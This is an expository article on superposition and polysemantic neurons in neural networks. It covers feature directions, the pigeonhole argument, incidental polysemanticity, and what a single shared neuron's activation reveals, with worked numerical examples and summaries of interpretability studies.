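# Superposition: What Neuron Activations Can and Cannot Reveal When Features Outnumber Neurons

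## Features, neurons and activations

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more properties of its input than it has neurons, along overlapping directions from which the properties can still be recovered. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated properties. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a neuron polysemantic. Superposition is studied in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal values. This work would be much easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point to neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that do, such as those that detect curves, but they think such neurons are rare in large language models.

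### Origin of the idea

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument decades earlier. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the phrase "grandmother cell" to Jerome Lettvin's 1969 lecture at MIT, in which he described a fictional neurosurgeon who cures a patient by removing the cells that encode the patient's mother, and then turns to grandmother cells. The joke mocked the idea that a complex concept might have its own few cells, though the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something close to it, which he called "gnostic units". On the rival view, distributed representation, the brain encodes a concept in a combination of neurons, each of which helps encode many concepts. Recordings from epilepsy patients seemed at first to support the grandmother cell, because one neuron fired selectively for pictures of Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron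 Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the same neuron also fired for her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow.

Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, raised the same question for machine learning researchers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result on words with several meanings, which showed that the embedding of "tie" is roughly a sum of more basic vectors. The most important of these vectors lie close to words for clothing and for competition records. Elhage and colleagues developed such observations into the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features almost perpendicular directions. According to the hypothesis, this works because few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues also trained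 very small networks and showed that this happens in them.

### Activations as a sum of feature directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the standard definition (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*), a layer takes a list of numbers $y$ and computes $\sigma(Ay + b)$. Training sets the weights in the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. The activation function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer outputs a list $h$ of $d$ numbers. Each position is a neuron, and the number at that position on a given input is the neuron's activation.

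Neurons are easy to count, since $d$ is a design choice. Features are less tangible. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French". It has a value, which is zero when the property is absent. In the additive picture, every feature $i$ also has a direction $w_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's value:

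$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n = Wx$$

Here $x$ lists the $n$ feature values, and the matrix $W$ has the $n$ directions as its columns. Suppose a layer has three neurons and represents four features, with these directions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is French | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The text mentions a dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The text is a question | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
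| The text contains a date | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Now take a question in French, with no dog and no date, for which "French" has the value 1 and "question" the value 2. The activations are

$$h = 1 \cdot (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \cdot (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.6,\ 2.0,\ 1.6)$$

Neuron 2 has the activation 2.0, of which 0.8 comes from "French" and 1.2 from "question". The layer holds only the total.

It is easy to confuse $W$ with the layer's weights $A$. Anyone with a copy of the network can read $A$ off the file. $W$ is a description of what the activations mean, and for a trained network researchers have to estimate it. It is also easy to read too much into the word "linear". Working out whether a text is French takes a great deal of nonlinear computation, and as Elhage and colleagues stress, only the step from feature values to activations is a weighted sum. (The letters vary between papers. Shi, Li and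 colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write $d$ for the number of features and $m$ for the number of neurons.)

The activations of a real network need not decompose like this. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do, at least approximately and on typical inputs. Elhage and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect it. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. That argument conflates two properties that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of activations gives a feature's value back. The two coincide when the directions are perpendicular, but when there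 are more features than neurons, the first can hold without the second. Much of the theory of superposition is about how much the two can differ.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) doubt that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, is a hypothesis. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version covers only some features, and no experiment can refute it, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test isn't one of those covered. Lee and colleagues would prefer researchers to state the claim for a single model, layer, feature and dataset.

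OthelloGPT is a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of activations, were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white stone. Linear probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer. The network did represent the board linearly, but it encoded whose stone was on each square rather than the stone's color, which was the feature people first thought to look for.

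### What counts as a feature

So the number $n$ depends on what one agrees to call a feature, and there is no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three.

The most permissive definition of a feature is any function of the input. Under this definition, just 20 distinct inputs allow $2^{20}$, or about a million, different yes-or-no features. It also includes functions that hardly look like features, such as "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car".

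A feature could instead be defined as a property that people can understand, but the number of features would then depend on which people are judging. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and that this should also count as a feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" mostly defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper treats this definition as tentative and acknowledges that it is slightly circular. Under it, the number of features, $n$, depends on the size of the hypothetical network and presumably on its training data.

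The definition of a feature matters for any claim that features outnumber neurons. If every function of the input is a feature, the claim is trivially true of any layer and uninformative about how the network works. If features are the items on a chosen list of concepts, the claim could be false when the layer is wide and the list is short. This problem does not arise in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, because the experimenters chose the number of features, $n$, but nobody knows $n$ for a trained language model.

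### When a neuron is a natural unit

The activations $h = Wx$ are a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the neurons are one choice of axes for that space. Nothing in the equation makes these axes special, so whether they are a good choice depends on what the network does with $h$ next.

The coordinates of a word embedding are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues argue that if you multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$, the network computes exactly what it did before, although the coordinates have changed. There is therefore little point in asking what the seventeenth coordinate means. Much the same is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) demonstrates this for a rotation $Q$ of the stream. Each set of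 weights that reads from the stream absorbs the inverse rotation, the two cancel because $QQ^\top = I$, and the results agree to about 14 decimal places. Only the normalisation step between the stream and those weights could prevent the cancellation, but *ARO* (2026) points out that RMSNorm, a common form of that step, commutes with rotations.

An activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its inputs and then rotating its outputs back can change the result. For example, a ReLU turns the neuron values $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If the pair is first rotated by 45°, it becomes $(1.41,\ 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot compensate for such a rotation. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), with ReLU and two similar functions, GELU and SiLU, the weights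 can compensate only for reordering the neurons and, for ReLU, rescaling them. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron responds to, but the answer may not be a single feature.

In practice, special coordinates do emerge in the residual stream of trained transformers, although the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect them there. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that the training algorithm Adam adjusts weights coordinate by coordinate and so treats the axes as special.

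Rotation also shows why a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each with its own neuron, and rotate the feature directions by 45°. A feature that produced $(1, 0)$ now produces $(0.71,\ 0.71)$, and both neurons respond to both features. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, their directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation recovers the original activations. Superposition depends on how much the feature directions overlap, which rotation doesn't change.

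### Three meanings of "dense"

Superposition is supposed to work when features are sparse, but people use "sparse" and its opposite, "dense", in at least three senses. In the sense that matters most for the theory, activity is dense when many of the $n$ features are active on the same input. People also call a single feature dense when it is active on most inputs, as "the text is in English" would be for a network whose inputs are mainly English. And they call a layer's activations dense when most of them are nonzero.

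These can vary separately. Ten features that are active on every input add only ten to the number active at once, which is little if there are a million features in all. The distinction between feature activity and neuron activity is the one that causes trouble, because neuroscience has its own vocabulary here and applies it to neurons. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, for instance, distinguishes population sparseness (how few neurons respond to one stimulus) from lifetime sparseness (how few stimuli one neuron responds to), and computes both with a formula that Vinje and Gallant introduced. For $N$ responses $r_1, \dots, r_N$ it is

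$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum r_i / N\right)^2 / \left(\sum r_i^2 / N\right)}{1 - 1/N}$$

which is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one differs from zero. The French question above has the neuron activations $(0.6,\ 2.0,\ 1.6)$, and their population sparseness is 0.23, which is fairly dense. Its feature values, listed in the order of the table, are $(1, 0, 2, 0)$. The same formula gives them 0.73. Half of the features are absent and yet no neuron is silent, since each active feature feeds more than one neuron.

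The gap widens with size. Our running example is a layer of $d = 4{,}096$ neurons that represents $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ features, of which $k = 50$ are active on any one input. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from any model. The layer has about 244 features per neuron, and if all features are equally common, each is active with probability $p = k/n = 0.00005$, or on one input in 20,000. The sizes fit Ivanitskiy and colleagues' characterisation of superposition, in which there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. This example has roughly $10^{235}$ such patterns.

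Suppose that each feature direction has length one and spreads evenly over all 4,096 neurons, with random signs. Its entry at each neuron then has size $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. If 50 of the million features are active, each with value 1, every neuron's activation is the sum of 50 such entries, which partly cancel and leave a total of typical size $\sqrt{50}/64 \approx 0.11$. The entries cancel exactly at about one neuron in nine, so about 3,600 neurons have nonzero activations even though only 50 features are active. A ReLU would also set the negative totals to zero, leaving about 1,800 neurons active.

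## The pigeonhole argument that neurons must be shared

When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. This follows from the pigeonhole principle: if ten pigeons sit in nine holes, some hole has two pigeons in it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the principle to rule out a layer in which every feature has a neuron to itself. Step by step, the argument is:

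1. The layer represents $n$ features.
2. $n$ is larger than $d$, the number of neurons.
3. Every represented feature makes at least one neuron respond.
4. Therefore, some neuron responds to two or more features.

To check the last step, we can choose one responding neuron for each feature. If these neurons were all different, there would be $n$ of them, but the layer has only $d$.

By the same count, some neuron must respond to at least $\lceil n/d \rceil$ features, where the brackets mean rounding up. If every neuron responded to fewer than $n/d$ features, the $d$ neurons together would account for fewer than $n$. In the running example, $n/d = 1{,}000{,}000/4{,}096 \approx 244.1$, so some neuron responds to at least 245 features. If each neuron responded to only 244, together they would account for at most 999,424 features and leave out at least 576.

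This conclusion is slightly weaker than the claim that some neuron is polysemantic, because counting features doesn't show whether they are unrelated. A network's million features could in principle be grouped into 4,096 subjects, with one neuron for each subject. Every neuron would then represent many features with a recognisable common theme.

### Whether the premises hold

The number $n$ covers only the features that the layer represents, and the inputs may have many more properties. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of an environment with 10 million features and a network of width 10,000 that represents just 10 of them, so it has far more neurons than features to represent. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trained toy model that ignores many features, depending on how much they matter to its training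 objective. The fact that texts can be about many things is therefore no evidence that a language model represents more features than it has neurons.

The number of features also depends on how finely one divides them. Elhage and colleagues discuss an example from neuroscience with sixteen stimuli, four shapes in each of four colors. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each color. If the features are "red", "triangle" and so on, there are eight of them and each has its own neuron. If the features are "red triangle", "blue square" and so on, there are sixteen, so by the pigeonhole argument some neuron must respond to at least two. The "red" neuron, for example, responds to four. The layer is the same under both descriptions. Elhage and colleagues' definition of a feature, which relies on a hypothetical larger network, might settle which description is right, but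 only for someone who can say what that network would do.

Language models raise the same difficulty with words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may all contain one word in different senses. A neuron that is active on both "river bank" and "savings bank" responds to two features if features are word senses, but only one if they are words. The earlier studies it reviews did not check for this. People can also divide features badly because they don't know the right concept. A commenter on the forum post imagines a researcher, new to thermodynamics, who finds that a network has a direction tracking entropy. The direction's value rises when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

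The premise that every represented feature makes at least one neuron respond is nearly true by definition. In the additive picture, a neuron responds to a feature if the feature's direction has a nonzero entry for that neuron. If all the entries were zero, the activations would be the same with and without the feature, so the layer would not represent it.

The argument also holds when each feature is spread over many neurons instead of assigned to one, and spreading increases the sharing. If each feature makes $s$ neurons respond, there are $ns$ pairs of a feature and a responding neuron, so some neuron responds to at least $\lceil ns/d \rceil$ features. In the running example, raising $s$ from 1 to 10 raises this minimum from 245 features to 2,442. If each feature is spread over all 4,096 neurons, every neuron responds to all million features.

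The premise is less secure if "respond" means something stronger. The forum post describes polysemantic neurons as ones that seem to have large, positive activations on unrelated concepts. In the running example, a feature with value 1 and an evenly spread direction changes each activation by only about 0.016. If a researcher ignores anything below 0.1, this feature on its own makes no neuron respond, and the premise fails. The argument therefore guarantees only that features share neurons in the sense of making nonzero contributions to them, and this sharing may not be visible to someone who looks at the inputs on which a neuron is most active.

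### Several features in one neuron's digits

An activation is a real number, and a real number has unlimited digits. Couldn't one neuron hold many features by using different digits for each? Elhage and colleagues give a simple scheme for packing two numbers $x$ and $y$, both at least 0 and below 1, into a single number $t$:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a whole number and $\lfloor Zx \rfloor$ is $Zx$ rounded down. For example, if $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.62$, then $\lfloor 3.7 \rfloor = 3$ and $t = 3.62/10 = 0.362$. To decode $t$, we multiply it by 10 and get 3.62. The whole part, 3, means that $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the fractional part, 0.62, is $y$.

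The scheme works, and its neuron responds to both $x$ and $y$, as the pigeonhole argument concludes, so it is not a counterexample. The objection would refute the claim that a neuron can hold only one feature, but the argument does not assume that.

The scheme also has two drawbacks. First, it needs precision, because any error in $t$ is multiplied by $Z$ in the reading of $y$. Errors near a boundary are worse. If $t$ should be 0.399 and comes out as 0.401, the first digit of $x$ changes from 3 to 4 and the reading of $y$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Second, the decoder has to be nonlinear, because no weighted sum can extract a digit. Rounding down involves sudden jumps, which a neural network can only approximate with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues found that the approximation can be crude. With slopes as wide as 0.1 and $Z$ as small as 3, the scheme still had a lower mean squared error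 than storing only one of the two numbers, or their average. They still think networks are unlikely to use such codes widely.

A single neuron could encode many features that are simply present or absent by giving each its own binary digit. Its activation would be $x_1/2 + x_2/4 + x_3/8 + \dots$, a weighted sum of feature values that fits the equation $h = Wx$. With a million features, however, the last would contribute $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, far too small for any number format used for neural networks to represent. The forum post raises a similar objection to theoretical constructions that store data in the bits of a network's weights, because these constructions often need exponentially large or small weights.

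Even with more modest precision, the layer has ample room for the information. If activations range from $-R$ to $R$ and a decoder can tell apart values that differ by $\delta$, each neuron has at most $1 + 2R/\delta$ distinguishable levels. Shi and colleagues note that $d$ neurons can then encode at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^d$ distinguishable messages. In the running example, numbering the roughly $10^{235}$ patterns of active features takes about 782 bits. If each neuron has 65,536 levels, or 16 bits, 49 neurons are enough to give every pattern its own code, though decoding it might require an enormous lookup table. The layer has 4,096 neurons, but this is too few to give each feature a separate coordinate from which a later layer could read its value with a simple operation.

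### What the count leaves open

The argument does not show that anyone can get the feature values back. Consider again the small layer with three neurons and the features "French", "dog", "question" and "date". A text in which "French" has the value 0.60 and "date" the value 0.91 produces the activations

$$0.60 \cdot (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 0.91 \cdot (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.36,\ 0.48,\ 0.91)$$

A text in which "dog" has the value 0.45 and "question" the value 0.80 produces

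$$0.45 \cdot (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6) + 0.80 \cdot (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.36,\ 0.48,\ 0.91)$$

No procedure could tell the French text with a date from the question about a dog using the activations alone. The premises and conclusion of the pigeonhole argument all hold in this layer.

The argument also does not show that any particular neuron responds to several features, because features may be distributed very unevenly. In the running example, 4,095 neurons could have one feature each, with the remaining 995,905 features all assigned to the last neuron. Elhage and colleagues found less extreme cases in toy models, where some neurons responded to a single feature and others to several. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), which used 512 features, a large fraction of neurons responded to just one feature even in networks with fewer than 512 neurons. Determining whether a given neuron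 is polysemantic therefore requires examining that neuron.

### Shared neurons without a shortage

The argument shows only that a shortage of neurons forces features to share them. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that there is a shortage, because neurons can respond to several features for other reasons. Neurons that resist a simple description are easy to find. The forum post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations.

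One is rotation, as in the example of two features with a neuron each whose directions turn by 45°. The directions become

$$w_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_2 = (-0.71,\ 0.71)$$

where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons now respond to both features although $n = d = 2$, and nothing has become harder to read. If the features have the values 3 and 2, the activations are

$$h = 3w_1 + 2w_2 = (0.71,\ 3.54)$$

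The inner product of $h$ with $w_1$ is $0.5 + 2.5 = 3$, and with $w_2$ it is $-0.5 + 2.5 = 2$. These equal the two feature values exactly, with no interference.

A layer of 4,096 neurons can also share every neuron among features without having more features than neurons. Because 4,096 is a power of two, there are 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions whose entries are all $1/64$ or $-1/64$. If a layer used these directions for 4,096 features, every neuron would respond to every feature. With 50 features active, each with value 1, its activations would typically be about 0.11 in size, just as in a layer with a million features and evenly spread directions. It would be hard to tell the two layers apart by looking at one neuron at a time. In the layer with 4,096 features, however, a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's value exactly, provided that no activation function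 has discarded the negative activations.

In a layer without a privileged basis, there is no reason why a trained network shouldn't do this. An activation function creates some pressure to align features with neurons, but the forum post argues that this pressure weakens when features are sparse. Alignment then matters mainly on the rare inputs where features occur together, and regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) or random noise in training may outweigh the pressure to align.

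The post also describes a case in which the computation itself mixes two inputs. A small ReLU network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximating each square with straight segments. Its neurons respond to both $x$ and $y$, although there are only two inputs to keep track of. One could reply that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the real features here, which brings back the problem of how to divide them.

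### Incidental polysemanticity

Two features can also end up on one neuron by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it happens even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Their research report *Incidental polysemanticity* sets out the experiment. The network is a small autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. It has $n$ inputs, one for each feature, and $d$ hidden neurons, with $d$ at least as large as $n$. Its output is $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, without any added constants. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. Training reduces the quantity

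$$\sum_i \Big[ (1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \|w_i\|_1 \Big]$$

The term $(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2$ is the error in reproducing the active feature, and it is zero when $w_i$ has length one. The sum over $j$ measures false signals on the other outputs. The last term, which has a small weight $\lambda$, penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_i$ and so favors directions that use few neurons.

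One solution gives each feature its own neuron. But two features can share a neuron if one has the entry 1 there and the other has $-1$. When the neuron's activation is 1, the ReLU at the output passes the first feature and sets the second to zero. When the activation is $-1$, it does the reverse. Since the two features are never active together during training, sharing the neuron causes no errors.

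The network's random starting weights determine which solution it reaches. At first, every feature has a small entry at every neuron. The pressure to make $w_i$ longer enlarges each entry in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all entries at the same rate. Entries above a threshold of about $\lambda/(1 - \|w_i\|^2)$ therefore grow, and the others shrink to zero. As $w_i$ approaches length one, the threshold rises and eliminates more entries until only one neuron is left, usually the one that had the largest entry at the start.

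By symmetry, two given features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability $1/d$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of such collisions is about $n^2/2d$. In half of them, the two entries have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one soon loses its place on the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the features don't interfere and both stay. The expected number of neurons with two features is therefore about $n^2/4d$.

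The group trained networks with $n = 256$ features and $d$ from 256 to 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to $n^2/d$, as predicted, and the factor of $1/4$ was also fairly accurate. For 256 neurons, the formula $n^2/4d$ gives 64 shared neurons. If each of those represents two features, the other 128 features need only 128 neurons, which leaves 64 neurons that represent no feature. For 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, the formula still gives four shared neurons.

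In this model, adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent sharing. Even with a million neurons for a million features, the formula predicts about 250,000 shared neurons, and reducing the expected number to one would take 250 billion neurons. The report suggests changing the course of training instead, for example by duplicating a shared neuron, adding a little noise to the copies and training further in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

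It's unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If two features that share a neuron were active together, their contributions would cancel, but the training data never include such inputs. One commenter predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero, if features were active independently and often enough. The group replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that it would be good to test this. They also concede that the penalty they used is uncommon and isn't the main reason neurons are special in modern networks, although Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can produce the same effect.

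*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* offers some independent support for the idea that the starting point matters. Among its networks with more than 512 neurons for 512 features, those that started with biases averaging zero ended up more polysemantic and performed worse than those that started with negative biases. For large models, the forum post offers no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition, and its guess is that superposition accounts for a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers see.

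### Overlap and recoverability

A definition of superposition therefore has to do more than count the features to which a neuron responds. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give one with two parts. They consider a layer with fewer neurons than features and choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A set $F$ of features is in superposition if:

1. for every feature $i$ in $F$ there is another feature $j$ in $F$ whose direction overlaps with it, so that $w_i \cdot w_j \neq 0$;
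2. there is a single decoder $\psi$ that estimates the value of every feature in $F$ from the activations with $R_i^2 \geq 1 - \varepsilon$.

The score $R_i^2$ compares the decoder's average squared error with the variance of the feature:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(x_i)}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect decoder and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the feature's average value. Because the error is averaged over inputs, a decoder can pass even if it fails on rare combinations of features. The two texts that the three-neuron layer cannot distinguish would barely lower the score if such combinations seldom occurred. The definition also allows any decoder, so even the code with one binary digit per feature qualifies if the arithmetic is exact. A claim of superposition is therefore not very informative until one knows which decoders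 are allowed.

The overlap condition depends on the inner products between feature directions, which a rotation $Q$ preserves: $(Qw_i) \cdot (Qw_j) = w_i \cdot w_j$. The two features rotated by 45° still don't meet the condition, even though their neurons look polysemantic. The rotation doesn't affect recoverability either, since a decoder can first undo it.

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if $n$ exceeds $d$, at least two feature directions overlap. How much they must overlap requires a separate calculation. Not every feature has to overlap with another, as Shi and colleagues note. In a layer with three neurons, three features could lie in the plane of the first two neurons while a fourth lies along the third neuron's axis. The count also doesn't change the recoverability condition.

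Lecomte and colleagues describe accidental pairs, in which two features have opposite signs on the same neuron. Their inner product is $-1$, and a ReLU decoder recovers both features as long as they are never active together. These pairs satisfy both conditions and fail to count as superposition only because the layer must also have fewer neurons than features.

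## What one shared neuron's activation tells an observer

In the running example, at least one neuron responds to 245 or more features. Suppose one of those features is French text, and an observer who can see only that neuron wants to know whether the text is French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the kind of neuron that would be ideal for this. Its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing it by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The shared neuron can also be active when the text isn't French, because at least 244 other features activate it. How much it reveals about whether the text is French depends mostly on how often those other features are active.

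### Bayes' rule for a single neuron

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each feature be on or off independently of the others, with probability $p = 0.00005$ of being on. The neuron fires whenever at least one of its 245 features is on, so it is silent only when all of them are off:

$$P(\text{fires}) = 1 - (1-p)^{245} = 1 - 0.99995^{245} \approx 0.0122$$

It therefore fires on about 1.2% of inputs. It always fires when the text is French, so Bayes' rule gives

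$$P(\text{French} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{1 \cdot p}{P(\text{fires})} = \frac{0.00005}{0.0122} \approx 0.0041$$

When the neuron fires, French text becomes 82 times more likely, but 99.6% of firings still occur on other text. In 99.4% of firings, exactly one feature is responsible, and it is equally likely to be any of 245 candidates. That leaves $\log_2 245 \approx 7.9$ bits of uncertainty, so identifying the feature would take about eight yes-or-no questions. Including the rare inputs with two or more active features raises the uncertainty to 8.0 bits.

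Seeing the neuron silent is more useful than seeing it fire, because silence rules out all 245 features at once. Before looking, the observer has only 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the features, because they are nearly always all off. Looking at the neuron removes about half of this uncertainty on average. When the neuron fires, however, the uncertainty rises to 8.0 bits, because a feature is on and the observer doesn't know which.

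If each feature is instead on with probability $p = 0.1$, then 24 or 25 of the 245 are on for a typical input. The neuron is silent on only about one input in 160 billion, so an observer learns almost nothing from seeing it fire.

| Probability that a feature is on | Inputs on which the neuron fires | Probability of the feature once it fires | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1.2% | 0.41% | 82-fold |
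| 0.1% | 22% | 0.46% | 4.6-fold |
| 1% | 91% | 1.1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | almost all | 10% | none |

The features of a real network are unlikely to be equally common, and their frequencies strongly affect what an observer can infer from the neuron's activation. If French texts made up 1% of the inputs and the other 244 features stayed at 0.005%, the same neuron with the same connections would fire on 2.2% of inputs, and 45% of those would be French.

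The calculation also favors the observer by assuming that the neuron has just 245 features. If all million features instead spread evenly over the layer, as in the earlier calculation, each of the 50 active features adds $1/64$ or $-1/64$ to every neuron. An activation of $8/64$ then means that 29 of the active features have positive entries at that neuron and 21 have negative ones. If French is one of the half million features with positive entries there, the probability that it is active rises from 0.005% to $29/500{,}000$, or 0.0058%.

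### Strong and weak activations

Real activations vary in size, and the size can help identify which feature is active. Suppose French has weight 1 at our neuron and each of the other 244 features has weight 0.25, with every active feature again having the value 1. An activation of 1.0 could come from French alone or from four of the other features together. With $p = 0.00005$, French alone is about 55,000 times more likely, because four rare features are almost never active at once. An activation of 0.25 comes from one of the other 244 features, but it doesn't show which one.

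This relies on feature values varying less than the weights do. If one of the weaker features can take the value 4, it can also produce an activation of 1.0. It also relies on features being active rarely. At $p = 0.1$, the weaker features contribute about 6.1 on average, and their total varies by more than French could add, so an activation of 7.0 raises the probability of French only from 10% to about 14%.

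The sparse case explains why a shared neuron can seem to represent a single concept. In a million texts, the French feature is on about 50 times and the other features about 12,200 times in total. A researcher who reads the 20 texts with the strongest activations will find only French ones and probably label the neuron "French". The label is correct for those 20 texts but describes only about 0.4% of the times the neuron fires.

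*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much such labels leave out in the image classifier ResNet-50. The network's units are channels, each of which applies one detector across the whole image. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. One popular labelling method uses only the 15 images that activate a channel most. On average, those images accounted for 0.258% of the channel's total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for only 31%. The measure counts changes in either direction, so some of the rest may be slight disturbances that had little to do with the channel's role.

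One of Oikarinen and Weng's examples resembles the invented French neuron. Unit 136 in a late layer responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Unit 140 is less mixed, responding to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies with the level. Oikarinen and Weng propose replacing a unit's single label with a weighted sum of concepts. For unit 136, the sum begins with 2.78 times "snowmobile" plus 2.60 times "ski". The sum is in effect an estimate of the unit's row in the matrix $W$, limited to the concepts on the list.

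Oikarinen and Weng had run into the problem earlier in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents an automatic labelling method for image networks. The labels fit the 0.1% of images that activate a neuron most well, but images from the top 1% and 5% show quite different concepts. These comparisons used the most interpretable neurons of two layers, so labels may well fit typical neurons worse. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that the labels of 100 randomly chosen units shifted from objects towards colors as the range of activations widened. Part of that shift occurs because a wider range overlaps more with every concept. But the mix of labels also differed between high and low ranges of the same size, which is harder to attribute to overlap.

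### The interpretability illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of an early language model, contains the best-known warning about top examples. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and in the top sentences from novels, characters were taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. An observer could have confidently labeled the neuron from any one of these sets alone.

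Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The change in priors from the French example is one explanation. If a neuron responds to song questions, dates and people's small actions, its top examples will depend on which of these the collection contains. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer another explanation, which does not require shared neurons. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. In a control experiment,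 annotators found patterns just as often in random directions (82%), which supports this explanation.

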